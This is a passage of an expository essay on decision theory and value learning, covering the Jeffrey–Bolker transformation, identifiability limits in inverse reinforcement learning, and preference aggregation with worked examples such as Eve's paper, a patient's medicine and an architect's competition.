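| Revisions | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Accepted | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Accepted or rejected | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

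Both accounts give Eve the same preferences, including indifference between a request for revisions and a final decision. In the second, she is more hopeful about the paper but also thinks revisions are nearly as good as acceptance.

The *Jeffrey–Bolker transformation* produces every such alternative. Choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and set

P′(E) = P(E) × [cV(E) + d]

V′(E) = [aV(E) + b] / [cV(E) + d]

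The numbers must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc must be positive.
- cV(E) + d must be positive for every proposition E, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.
- cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

Eve's second account comes from a = 3/2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2. To see why her ranking survives, take any two propositions A and B and subtract their new values:

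V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × [V(A) − V(B)] / ([cV(A) + d] × [cV(B) + d])

The conditions make everything on the right positive except V(A) − V(B), so the new difference has the same sign as the old one and the ranking doesn't change. Bolker also proved that no other pairs fit the ranking.

The third condition leaves three of the four numbers free. Two of these change only the zero and the unit of V, as in any theory of expected utility. The other, c, changes the probabilities. For Eve, c can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, so her probability of acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3. Her probability of revisions stays at 1/3 because she values revisions exactly as much as her situation as a whole, and cV + d equals 1 for any proposition with that value.

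If values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, this freedom disappears. Suppose c is 0.001 and d is 1. News with a value of −2,000 would then have its probability multiplied by −1, which is impossible. A negative c would likewise make the probability of sufficiently good news negative, so c must be 0 and P is unique. Values that are unlimited in only one direction do not make P unique, because a suitable transformation turns them into limited ones. London and Mohseni describe the pair as unique apart from the scale of utility and a compensating rescaling of P. That is correct if values have no upper or lower limit, but Eve's two accounts show that it fails when they have both.

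It is hard to know whether a real person's values are unlimited in this sense. Broome notes that having no best and no worst prospect is necessary but not sufficient, and he finds Jeffrey's full condition "intuitively opaque". Savage's framework excludes unlimited utilities because someone could combine them into a gamble with infinite expected utility.

### Left World and Right World

An example from Abram Demski shows how strange the alternative beliefs can be. A traveller must take a left or a right path, and does not know which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). She thinks the worlds are equally likely. Before she decides, she also thinks she is equally likely to take either path in either world,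 so each of the four cases has probability 1/4.

We can draw each proposition as an arrow that goes P units across and Q units up. The proposition's value is the slope of its arrow, and joining two incompatible propositions means adding their arrows. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle, the steepest stays the steepest, provided that none of them reaches the vertical. This rotation is one case of the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation. The table shows the result of turning the traveller's arrows 30° anticlockwise and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

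| | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left path overall | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Right path overall | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

She should go left on either account, and each world keeps its overall probability of 50%. But after the rotation, her choice counts as evidence about where she is. If she goes left, she is 75% likely to be in Right World, where left is the wrong way, and if she goes right, she is 69% likely to be in Left World. The new stakes make up for this, because the difference between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World but only from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World.

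Nothing in the traveller's ranking of news counts against the second account. Most people would reject it because taking a path doesn't normally tell anyone where the city is, but they would be relying on their own sense of what is reasonable to believe.

The choice between the accounts matters when one person's values are combined with someone else's probabilities. Suppose an assistant has inferred the values in the last column, and has good evidence that the chance of Left World is 30% whichever path she takes. By her original values, the left path is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05 and the right path is worth 0.05, so she should go right. By the inferred values, the left path is worth 0.3 × 3.73 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 1.16 and the right path 0.98, so the assistant sends her left. If she had received the evidence herself, both accounts would have correctly predicted that she would go right.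 An observer can therefore predict someone's choices perfectly and still advise her badly, as in Tsakas's example of the paralysed man and his wife.

The assistant goes wrong because it assumes her path is not evidence about the world, while the values it has inferred only work with beliefs that treat her path as evidence. This is related to a well-known objection to Jeffrey's theory. Broome describes two twins who think alike, each of whom can be nice or nasty to the other. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. Suppose each twin thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will act as she does. The news that she will be nice is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, and the news that she will be nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet a twin gets more by being nasty whatever her sister does, and being nice does not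 cause her sister to be nice.

Broome accepts that this may count against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but defends it as a theory of how good things are, since a twin would be right to be pleased to learn that she was going to be nice. The objection also lets an observer tell the two accounts of the traveller apart. If he knows that she considers only what her actions cause, he can give her evidence that lowers the chance of Left World to 30%. She will then go right if the first account is correct and left if the second is. But he would have to know how she makes decisions before he could use her decisions to learn what she believes.

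The example also gives the traveller probabilities for her own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that the philosopher Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued that people often need them to deliberate.

### Priors as part of preference

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described the same freedom in a way that makes belief and value look interchangeable. If we choose the scale of utility so that no value is negative and Q adds up to 1, then Q is formally a probability function too. For Eve, this means doubling her values, which gives a Q of 0 for rejection, 1/3 for revisions and 2/3 for acceptance. When she learns something, we can update P and Q separately by Bayes' rule, and their ratio still ranks the remaining possibilities.

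We can also mix the two functions without changing the ranking:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

Q′ = βP + (1 − β)Q

This works whenever α is greater than β and P′ remains positive. If α is 1/2, Eve's new probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, as in her second account. Her beliefs in that account are therefore an equal mixture of her original beliefs and values.

Nesov concluded that the prior is an integral part of preference. On this view, a designer who gives an AI a prior has already partly decided what it will want, and cannot settle how to choose a prior without considering values. Demski adds that the picture makes it more natural to treat probabilities as measuring how much an agent cares about each world.

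But Nesov also gave an example showing that P cannot be just anything. If three outcomes are equally likely, and the first is better than the second and the second better than the third, then "first or third" must be better than "second or third". So if Eve thinks her three results equally likely, she must prefer "accepted or rejected" to "revisions or rejected". If she instead thinks acceptance has a 10% chance, revisions 60% and rejection 30%, but keeps her original values of 1, 1/2 and 0, her preference reverses. "Accepted or rejected" is then worth 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because it most likely means rejection, while "revisions or rejected" is worth 0.3/0.9 = 0.33.

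If a designer had given an AI equal probabilities for the three results, no utilities it could learn would fit this preference. That supports Nesov's point that a prior limits which preferences an AI can represent. It also means a person's ranking contains information about her probabilities, since it rules out most alternatives.

### Low probability and low concern

If utility can depend on the state, an observer cannot tell from an agent's choices between acts whether the agent thinks a possibility unlikely or simply cares little about it, since the observer can rescale probability and utility together and still account for the same choices. These results do not show that belief and value are indistinguishable in every setting.

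Rankings of news are more informative than choices. April and Autumn made identical donations to alignment research, although April valued success at 10 billion lives and Autumn at 100 trillion. If asked whether they would rather learn that the research will succeed or that some unrelated discovery will save a trillion lives, April should choose the unrelated discovery and Autumn the success of the research. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation never reverses a preference, so it cannot convert April's beliefs and values into Autumn's.

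Similarly, Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation could not show whether money would be worth less to him if she died. But he can say whether he would be happier to learn "I have won $100 and she is alive" or "I have won $100 and she has died". Samet and Schmeidler count something as a full consequence only if adding detail does not change how welcome it is. "I have won $100" fails that test for Mr Smith, so his ranking reveals the dependence that Savage's method could not detect.

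They also show which probabilities a ranking of news identifies. Eve is equally happy with an acceptance from Alice or from Bob, so her ranking fixes the probability of each, given that the journal accepts the paper. The same is true within any group of possibilities that she values equally. Her ranking leaves open only how likely the better results are compared with the worse ones, and the probabilities compatible with it form a single line from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. Samet and Schmeidler prove that greater optimism always comes with greater "contentment", meaning that going from a good result to a better one adds relatively less value. Eve's ranking can therefore be the same whether she is optimistic and would be content with revisions or is pessimistic and badly wants an acceptance.

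Changing one free number, c, can still greatly change the beliefs and values attributed to Eve. With c = −1, her probability of acceptance is 1/6 and revisions are worth 1/4. With c = 1, the probability is 1/2 and revisions are worth 3/4. Rejection is likelier than acceptance in the first case, but the two are equally likely in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes explain why this kind of difference is unavoidable. When a person has beliefs about endlessly divisible possibilities, two probability functions that put all of them in the same order of likelihood must be identical. Any two different functions that fit her preference ranking must therefore order at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood.

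These results also need a different kind of data from theorems about bets. Eve cannot choose between an acceptance and a request for revisions, so an observer has to ask her which she would rather hear about. Samet and Schmeidler reply that companies and governments already collect huge numbers of statements about what people want and use them to predict behaviour. They also cite research in which brain signals recorded while people looked at products predicted their later choices. That is encouraging for simple preferences between products, but Bolker's theorem requires a consistent ranking of every proposition a person considers possible, including combinations she has never thought about.

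### Is it only a trick?

A sceptic might object that the transformation is a mathematical trick. Anyone can assign numbers to a ranking, write each number as a ratio, and call the denominator "probability". Unsurprisingly, other ratios give the same order, and this need not imply anything about belief.

Part of the answer is that the bottom half must add up over incompatible propositions, and averages weighted by it must reproduce the whole ranking. Eve's ranking forces it to be exactly 1/3 for revisions. But a function that meets these conditions need not describe what goes on in her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes similarly concede, about Savage's theorem, that an agent's actual beliefs and desires might be quite different from the ones a theorist derives. They argue that belief and desire are still the best explanation of why the agent's preferences have this form.

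The objection is a good reason not to conclude from the transformation that belief and value are really one thing, because one of several possible descriptions may still be right. But it does not weaken the conclusion about evidence. If several probability functions fit a person's entire stated ranking of possible news, an AI that has only that ranking cannot determine which of them, if any, describes her beliefs.

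Others would start from belief and leave out preference. Elliott (2024), in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes "epistemic" approaches, such as comparing how confident people are in different things, from approaches that rely on how beliefs and desires together produce choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Joyce's argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability for the sake of accuracy, whatever the believer wants. Samet and Schmeidler (2018), in an earlier version of their paper, also suggest that judgements of likelihood are independent of bets and may come before them. People often say that one thing is more likely than another, though they seldom bet.

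If this is right, there is a fact about whether the traveller treats her path as evidence, and she can probably tell us what it is, even though we can't infer it from her ranking of news. This is a good defence of the view that belief and value are distinct, but it helps an observer only if he can learn her beliefs in some other way, such as by asking her. Much of Nesov's problem also remains, because the laws of probability rule out incoherent beliefs but allow a huge number of priors, so a designer still has to choose one.

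### Restoring a single probability function

Bolker and Jeffrey explained that their theory leaves more freedom than Savage's because it starts from a smaller set of preferences. Other theories, including Savage's, also require preferences about gambles that attach any result to any event. Broome's example is a gamble in which the next toss of a coin determines whether tomorrow's weather is fine. No coin can do that, so a person has to imagine a world with different causes to rank the gamble. In Jeffrey's theory, she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, so her ranking contains less information.

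| What the agent ranks | Freedom in the probabilities | Freedom in the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries with known chances (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | None, because they are given | Zero and unit |
| Acts, if a consequence has the same worth in every state (Savage) | None | Zero and unit |
| Acts, if its worth can depend on the state | Any probabilities that rule out no state she cares about | Rescaled to match, with a separate zero in each state |
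| Propositions (Jeffrey and Bolker) | One number, or none if values have no upper or lower limit | Zero and unit, once that number is set |
| Propositions, with likelihoods or conditionals added | None | Zero and unit |

Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, partly because it doesn't give a unique answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many are reluctant to attribute beliefs to people that their preferences do not reveal. Joyce thinks the theory is right not to determine beliefs uniquely, because no reasonable conditions on preference alone should be enough to do so. A comment under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly treats this lack of uniqueness as built-in imprecision that further assumptions can remove.

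Joyce himself removes it by adding a second ranking, in which the person says which propositions she thinks are more likely. If Eve says that acceptance and rejection are equally likely, c must be 0, and only her first account remains. If she says that acceptance is more likely, c must be positive, and we can narrow it down by comparing acceptance with revisions, which have probability 1/3 on every account. Her ranking also fixes how that third divides into smaller possibilities, such as revisions requested on a Monday, so we can ask whether acceptance is more likely than various combinations of these. One accurate answer about belief is enough to correct all her utilities as well, but a false answer would distort them all.

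Richard Bradley showed that we can get the same result by adding conditionals to the propositions a person ranks, such as "if Alice is the editor, the journal will accept the paper". Conditionals link an outcome to a condition, somewhat as Savage's acts do, so they supply some of the comparisons that Jeffrey left out. The person's ranking must then satisfy further axioms, and it may be harder to say how welcome a conditional is than how welcome an acceptance would be.

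Samet and Schmeidler obtain a unique pair by varying what the agent has done. Eve values "journal J would accept the paper" and "journal J would reject it" differently, so the test for likelihood cannot be used to compare them directly. But suppose she had sent the paper to another journal, which would ask for revisions whether J would accept it or not. She would then value both propositions equally, and her preference between them under the test would show which she thinks likelier. If her rankings for all such acts are consistent with one another, they determine P uniquely, and V up to the choice of zero and unit. This requires a ranking for every way of assigning results to states that leaves each result possible. When results are detailed enough to handle the case of Mr Smith, these acts, like Savage's, include some that nobody could perform.

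## Theorems about learning rewards from behaviour

To learn how Eve ranks the possible news, someone has to ask her, but an AI can record what people do without asking them. It might have years of data on how one person drives, shops or takes her medicine. An observer can learn more from this data than from a single bet, because it covers many choices made in changing circumstances.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

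Researchers usually model such behaviour as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. She gets a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A discount factor β between 0 and 1 measures her patience, since a reward one step later counts for only β times as much as the same reward now. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what it is likely to lead to:

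Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′|s, a) × V(s′)

where V(s′) is the total she can expect to collect from s′ onwards. If p stands for what she expects to happen, then p represents her beliefs, while r and β represent her values.

Suppose a patient is unwell today and can take a medicine that is certain to make her well tomorrow. Taking it is unpleasant and has a reward of −4. Being well tomorrow is worth 10, being unwell is worth 0, and nothing after tomorrow matters. If β is 0.9, taking the medicine is worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, and skipping it is worth 0.

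She will sometimes skip it anyway. In the standard model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the difference in their worth, so she takes the medicine about 148 times for every time she skips it. An observer can work out from how often she skips it how much more taking it is worth. If she never skipped it, he would learn only that taking it was worth more than skipping it.

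*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

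Can a policy fix someone's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once? Rawat and Rust count the unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor come to

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers, while the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1). For ten states and three actions, that is 321 unknowns against 20 observations. (This count treats one reward per state as known and ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A strict count gives 301 unknowns.) Almost all of the unknowns are beliefs.

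### Wanting to be well or liking the medicine

Suppose the observer somehow knows all of a person's beliefs and her discount factor. With ten states and three actions, he still has 30 rewards to find from 20 numbers, which leaves one number free for each state. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this freedom in 1999 as *reward shaping*. Pick any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward function with

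r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′|s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

For the patient, let h be 10 for being well tomorrow and 0 for everything else.

| | She wants to be well | She likes the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the medicine | −4 | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
| Reward for skipping it | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for being well tomorrow | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Total worth of taking the medicine | 5 | 5 |
| Total worth of skipping it | 0 | 0 |

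Both accounts predict that she takes the medicine 148 times for each time she skips it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that shaping never changes the choice probabilities. Shaping changes the worth of every action in a state by the same amount, h(s), so it preserves the differences between actions, and the probabilities depend only on those differences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the converse, that if two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities with the same beliefs and discount factor, shaping with some h turns one into the other.

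For any person, one such reward function sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. The model then fits her behaviour perfectly. This reward function describes someone who likes each action exactly as much as she is inclined to take it and never needs to think ahead.

An assistant needs to know why the patient takes the medicine. If a tasteless pill works just as well, a patient who wants to be well should switch to it, and one who likes the medicine should not. The same difficulty arose with the woman who ate vegetables instead of ice cream. The observer has made no mistake about the patient's beliefs, so separating belief from value perfectly would still leave him unsure whether she values the medicine or its effects.

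An experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" shows how this matters for machines. Rawat and Rust report that Justin Fu and colleagues trained one ant with a method whose learned reward depended on how the ant's body normally moved. That ant failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. They trained another with a method that tries to split what it learns into a reward and a shaping term, and this ant found a new way to crawl. But Fu's guarantee that the split is correct holds only if the result of each action is certain and rewards depend only on the state. The patient's dislike of taking medicine breaks the second condition because it is a reward for an action.

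### An unlikely prize or a small one

Observers rarely know what people believe, which creates a separate problem. Suppose an architect can either enter a competition or take a paid job, and she enters whenever the job is worth less than 10 to her. She might think she has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100 to her, or a 50% chance of winning one worth 20. Both give the competition an expected value of 10, so both predict the same choices, as with Mr Smith's bets.

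A second competition could separate them. Suppose it offers the same prize, but the organisers draw the winner by lot and everyone has a 30% chance. Entering is worth 30 if the prize is worth 100, but 6 if the prize is worth 20. If she could take a job worth 15 instead, she should enter in the first case and take the job in the second.

This works only if the observer knows what she believes about the draw. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to her, but she suspects the organisers of cheating and thinks her chance is 6%. She then enters only if the job is worth less than 6. An observer who assumes she believes the official 30% will conclude that the prize is worth 20 to her, and that she thought she had a 50% chance in the original competition. Each new setting adds an observation, but if her belief there is unknown, it also adds an unknown.

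He could also infer her beliefs from her values. If he knew that the prize was worth 20 to her, he could work out that she gave herself a 50% chance. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues do this for professional tennis players. They assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then use where players aim their serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. The assumption is reasonable for tennis, though it would be wrong for a player who was saving energy for the next set. The stakes are less clear in most decisions that people might want an AI's help with.

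Patience is a third factor, alongside belief and reward. The patient's 9 points for being well tomorrow could come from a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, or from a reward of 18 and a discount factor of 0.5. She could also be less sure that the medicine works and care more about being well. We can infer only the product of the three from her choices. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often assume a discount factor, although Abbring and Daljord have shown that behaviour can identify it if people's beliefs are correct and their rewards meet certain restrictions.

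### People who may not be rational

So far the observer has assumed that people choose fairly well, given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns her rewards into behaviour. The planner includes her false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases as well as her reasoning. An AI sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts from it.

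Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. The theorem already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing her in more environments cannot help. They also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the AI could do. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function consistent with her behaviour under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function.

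Most of these planners are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, does not rule them all out. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

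| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

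If a planner and reward function fit her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function generates that behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each pair in the table needs only that shortest program plus a few extra lines, so no correct account can be much simpler than those pairs.

A similar argument applies to a sensible account of her rewards and planning. If we reverse the sign of all her rewards and use a planner that reverses them back before doing anything else, the new pair predicts the same behaviour and its description is barely longer. But an AI that adopted the reversed rewards would work against everything she wants.

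One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the correct account of human beings is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their result covers only languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number in a list. Ordinary languages can do this, so without an independent reason to favour a special language, the objection doesn't show that simplicity can identify the correct account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much either, because the planner that ignores rewards is also fast.

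They only conjecture that a sensible account would be *more* complex than the absurd ones. They argue that any sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments. A sensible account would need extra information to settle all this.

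But the shortest program for human behaviour might itself combine goals with a method of planning. The sensible account would then be about as short as the absurd ones, and the conjecture would be false. Length still couldn't single out the sensible account, because the account with all the signs reversed would be about as short too.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, explains why it matters more here than in physics when two theories fit the evidence equally well. No evidence could distinguish general relativity from a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. This does no harm, because engineers could use either theory. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions for ever, but an AI would act very differently depending on which one it used. A commenter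 gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An AI might decide that she doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some weakness. Or it might decide that she really wants heroin, since she would seek it out once she had tried it, and that avoiding it is her mistake.

People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. They do not think an AI could learn all of these from behaviour alone, so designers would have to supply some of them. The theorem is an argument against learning values with no assumptions about people. It does not show how much a few good assumptions would achieve.

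Assuming that people are rational would not be enough to infer their rewards from their behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so the player with the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning pair. She is rational in both cases, but her rewards in one are the negative of those in the other, so an observer who doesn't know her beliefs can't tell from the call whether she wants to win or lose.

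We could tell these cases apart if we could inspect her procedure. One version of Alice calculates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above half. The other estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below half. But we would have to know which part of the procedure represented the chance of winning, which is hard to establish for a human brain. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would settle the matter for most people, but it again relies on knowing what she believes.

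### Assuming that people believe the truth

Economists often deal with unknown beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's probabilities match the real ones. An observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. In the example with ten states and three actions, the assumption removes all 300 belief terms from Rawat and Rust's count.

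The assumption also rules out mistakes, such as the doctor prescribing penicillin to an allergic patient. If the architect thought her chance of winning was 10% when it was really 50%, an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that the prize is worth 20 to her, although it is worth 100.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that people who are only slightly wrong can cause large errors in the reward function inferred from their behaviour. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two functions that rank all policies alike are at distance 0. However small the error in the transition probabilities an observer assumes, he cannot be sure that the reward function he infers is within 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance the two are almost unrelated. The result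 holds for all the standard models of how people choose, and a similar one holds for small errors in the discount factor.

This can happen with a coin toss. Suppose someone would gain a million points if the coin lands heads and lose a million if it lands tails. If she thinks the coin is fair, the toss is worth nothing to her on average, and she behaves like a person who doesn't care how it lands. But if the chance of heads is really 50.1%, the toss is worth 2,000 points to her and still nothing to the other person. An observer who cannot see the stakes cannot tell how much a small error in the probabilities matters. These theorems concern the worst case, though, and most people do not have enormous stakes that happen to cancel out. The theorems show that near-accurate beliefs alone do not make the inference safe, but they give little indication of how large the errors would usually be.

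Many recent methods avoid having to estimate the transition probabilities, but they still assume that people's expectations match what actually happens. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialised fiction and pay to unlock chapters. Whether a reader buys the next chapter depends on how good she expects the story to be. It is unclear how to model that expectation, so the method uses the chapters that actually came next. If readers expected a better story than they got, the method would wrongly attribute their purchases to a liking for the chapters they bought. Standard methods in economics do estimate rewards and probabilities together, but they use the same probabilities for what people expect and for what actually happens. Some researchers have instead tried to infer people's values and mistaken beliefs together in experiments.

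### Fixing one reward in each state

Even with rational expectations and a known discount factor, reward shaping leaves one number free for each state. Economists often remove this freedom by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, because the cost of a new one was known. Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero from then on.

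Kang explains that the observer first infers the difference in value between two actions from the odds that the agent chooses one over the other. Because one action's reward is known, the observer can then calculate the value of every state. Subtracting the value of what comes next from each action's value gives that action's reward.

Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation, "not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The patient example shows how both can be right. Suppose an observer sets the reward for skipping the medicine to zero, which is correct, and does the same for whatever she does tomorrow when she is well. He will conclude that taking the medicine is itself worth 5 to her and that being well is worth nothing. These rewards fit her present behaviour perfectly, so as long as nothing changes, he has only chosen a scale. But if the medicine stopped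 working and she knew it, he would wrongly expect her to keep taking it.

### Watching people in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues show that observing someone in a second environment can also identify her reward function, without any assumption about particular rewards. Her behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or with two different discount factors, determines the function except for a constant added to every reward.

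Suppose the patient learns that the medicine has stopped working. Taking it is now worth −4, so she skips it about 55 times for every time she takes it. The observer can infer that she dislikes the medicine. Since taking it was worth 5 when it worked, the prospect of being well must have contributed 9, so being well tomorrow is worth 10.

The proof assumes that her rewards stay the same and that the observer knows the transition probabilities she acts on. If nobody has told her that the medicine no longer works, she will keep taking it. An observer who thinks she knows it does not work will conclude that she likes the medicine and does not care about being well. The second environment has removed the ambiguity about shaping, but he still infers the wrong rewards because he is mistaken about what she believes.

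The environments must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues point out that if the environments are nearly the same, small errors in measuring an expert's behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Since demonstrations are hard to collect, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing which of the available environments to watch an expert in, with guarantees about how many demonstrations they need. Relying on one environment is risky. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned under one set of transition probabilities can be as wrong as possible under another, even when the two sets are almost identical.

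### Predictions that survive

Predictions can be reliable even when the reward function inferred from behaviour is not. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data.

For example, suppose the patient has to pay for her medicine, which lowers her reward by 3. Taking it is now worth −4 − 3 + 9 = 2 if she wants to be well, and 5 − 3 = 2 if she likes the medicine. The observer can predict how often she will take it without knowing which is true. Suppose instead that the medicine is free but works only 40% of the time. Taking it is then worth −4 + 0.4 × 9 = −0.4 if she wants to be well, and still 5 if she likes it. In general, shaping does no harm if the rewards change by known amounts and the transition probabilities stay the same.

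A different set of predictions still holds when beliefs are unknown. A 3-point entry fee lowers the value of entering from 10 to 7 on either account of the architect, and doubling the value of the prize raises it to 20. The predictions differ if the winner also gets a bonus worth 10 points. Entering is then worth 0.1 × 110 = 11 if she thinks she has a 10% chance of winning, and 0.5 × 30 = 15 if she thinks she has a 50% chance.

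Researchers often want to use rewards for more ambitious purposes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of estimating how much reward a person would collect if the transition probabilities changed. Value learning has the same problem. If an assistant learns that the architect really has a 30% chance of winning the original competition, it cannot tell whether to advise her to enter or to take a job worth 15, because her past choices are equally consistent with a prize worth 100 and one worth 20.

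## Theorems about combining people who disagree

The patient and the architect each had one set of beliefs and one set of values, but an AI that works for a family, a company or a country has to combine several of each. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the set of preferences everyone shares shrinks rapidly as the group grows, so the AI will have to trade off some people's wishes against others'. Economists have studied such trade-offs since the 1950s.

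### People who share beliefs

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, found that a simple rule is enough when people agree about probabilities. The theorem assumes that every member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group's own ranking does too. It also assumes a *Pareto condition*, which is that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

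U_group = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + b

Suppose two sisters share a robot that plans their weekends. Anna values the beach at 10 and the museum at 0, while Beth values the beach at 0 and the museum at 6. Tossing a coin between the two is worth 5 to Anna and 3 to Beth. If a picnic is also worth 5 to Anna and 3 to Beth, both sisters are indifferent between the coin toss and the picnic, so the robot must score them equally. If it scores the beach at 10 and the museum at 6, it must score the coin toss, and therefore the picnic, at 8, which is the sum of the sisters' values.

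The theorem does not determine how much weight each sister should get. Stronger Pareto conditions make the weights positive, but the robot's designer still has to choose them. Harsanyi saw the result as support for utilitarianism. Broome thinks this may be an overstatement, and notes that a weighted sum seems, at first sight, to give no value to equality.

Harsanyi's own proof used chances that everyone knows, as with the coin toss. Most groups also disagree about what is likely.

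### Why the sum fails when beliefs differ

Giving a group one probability function and one utility function, each a compromise between those of its members, generally conflicts with the Pareto condition. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, as did Mongin (1995) in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*.

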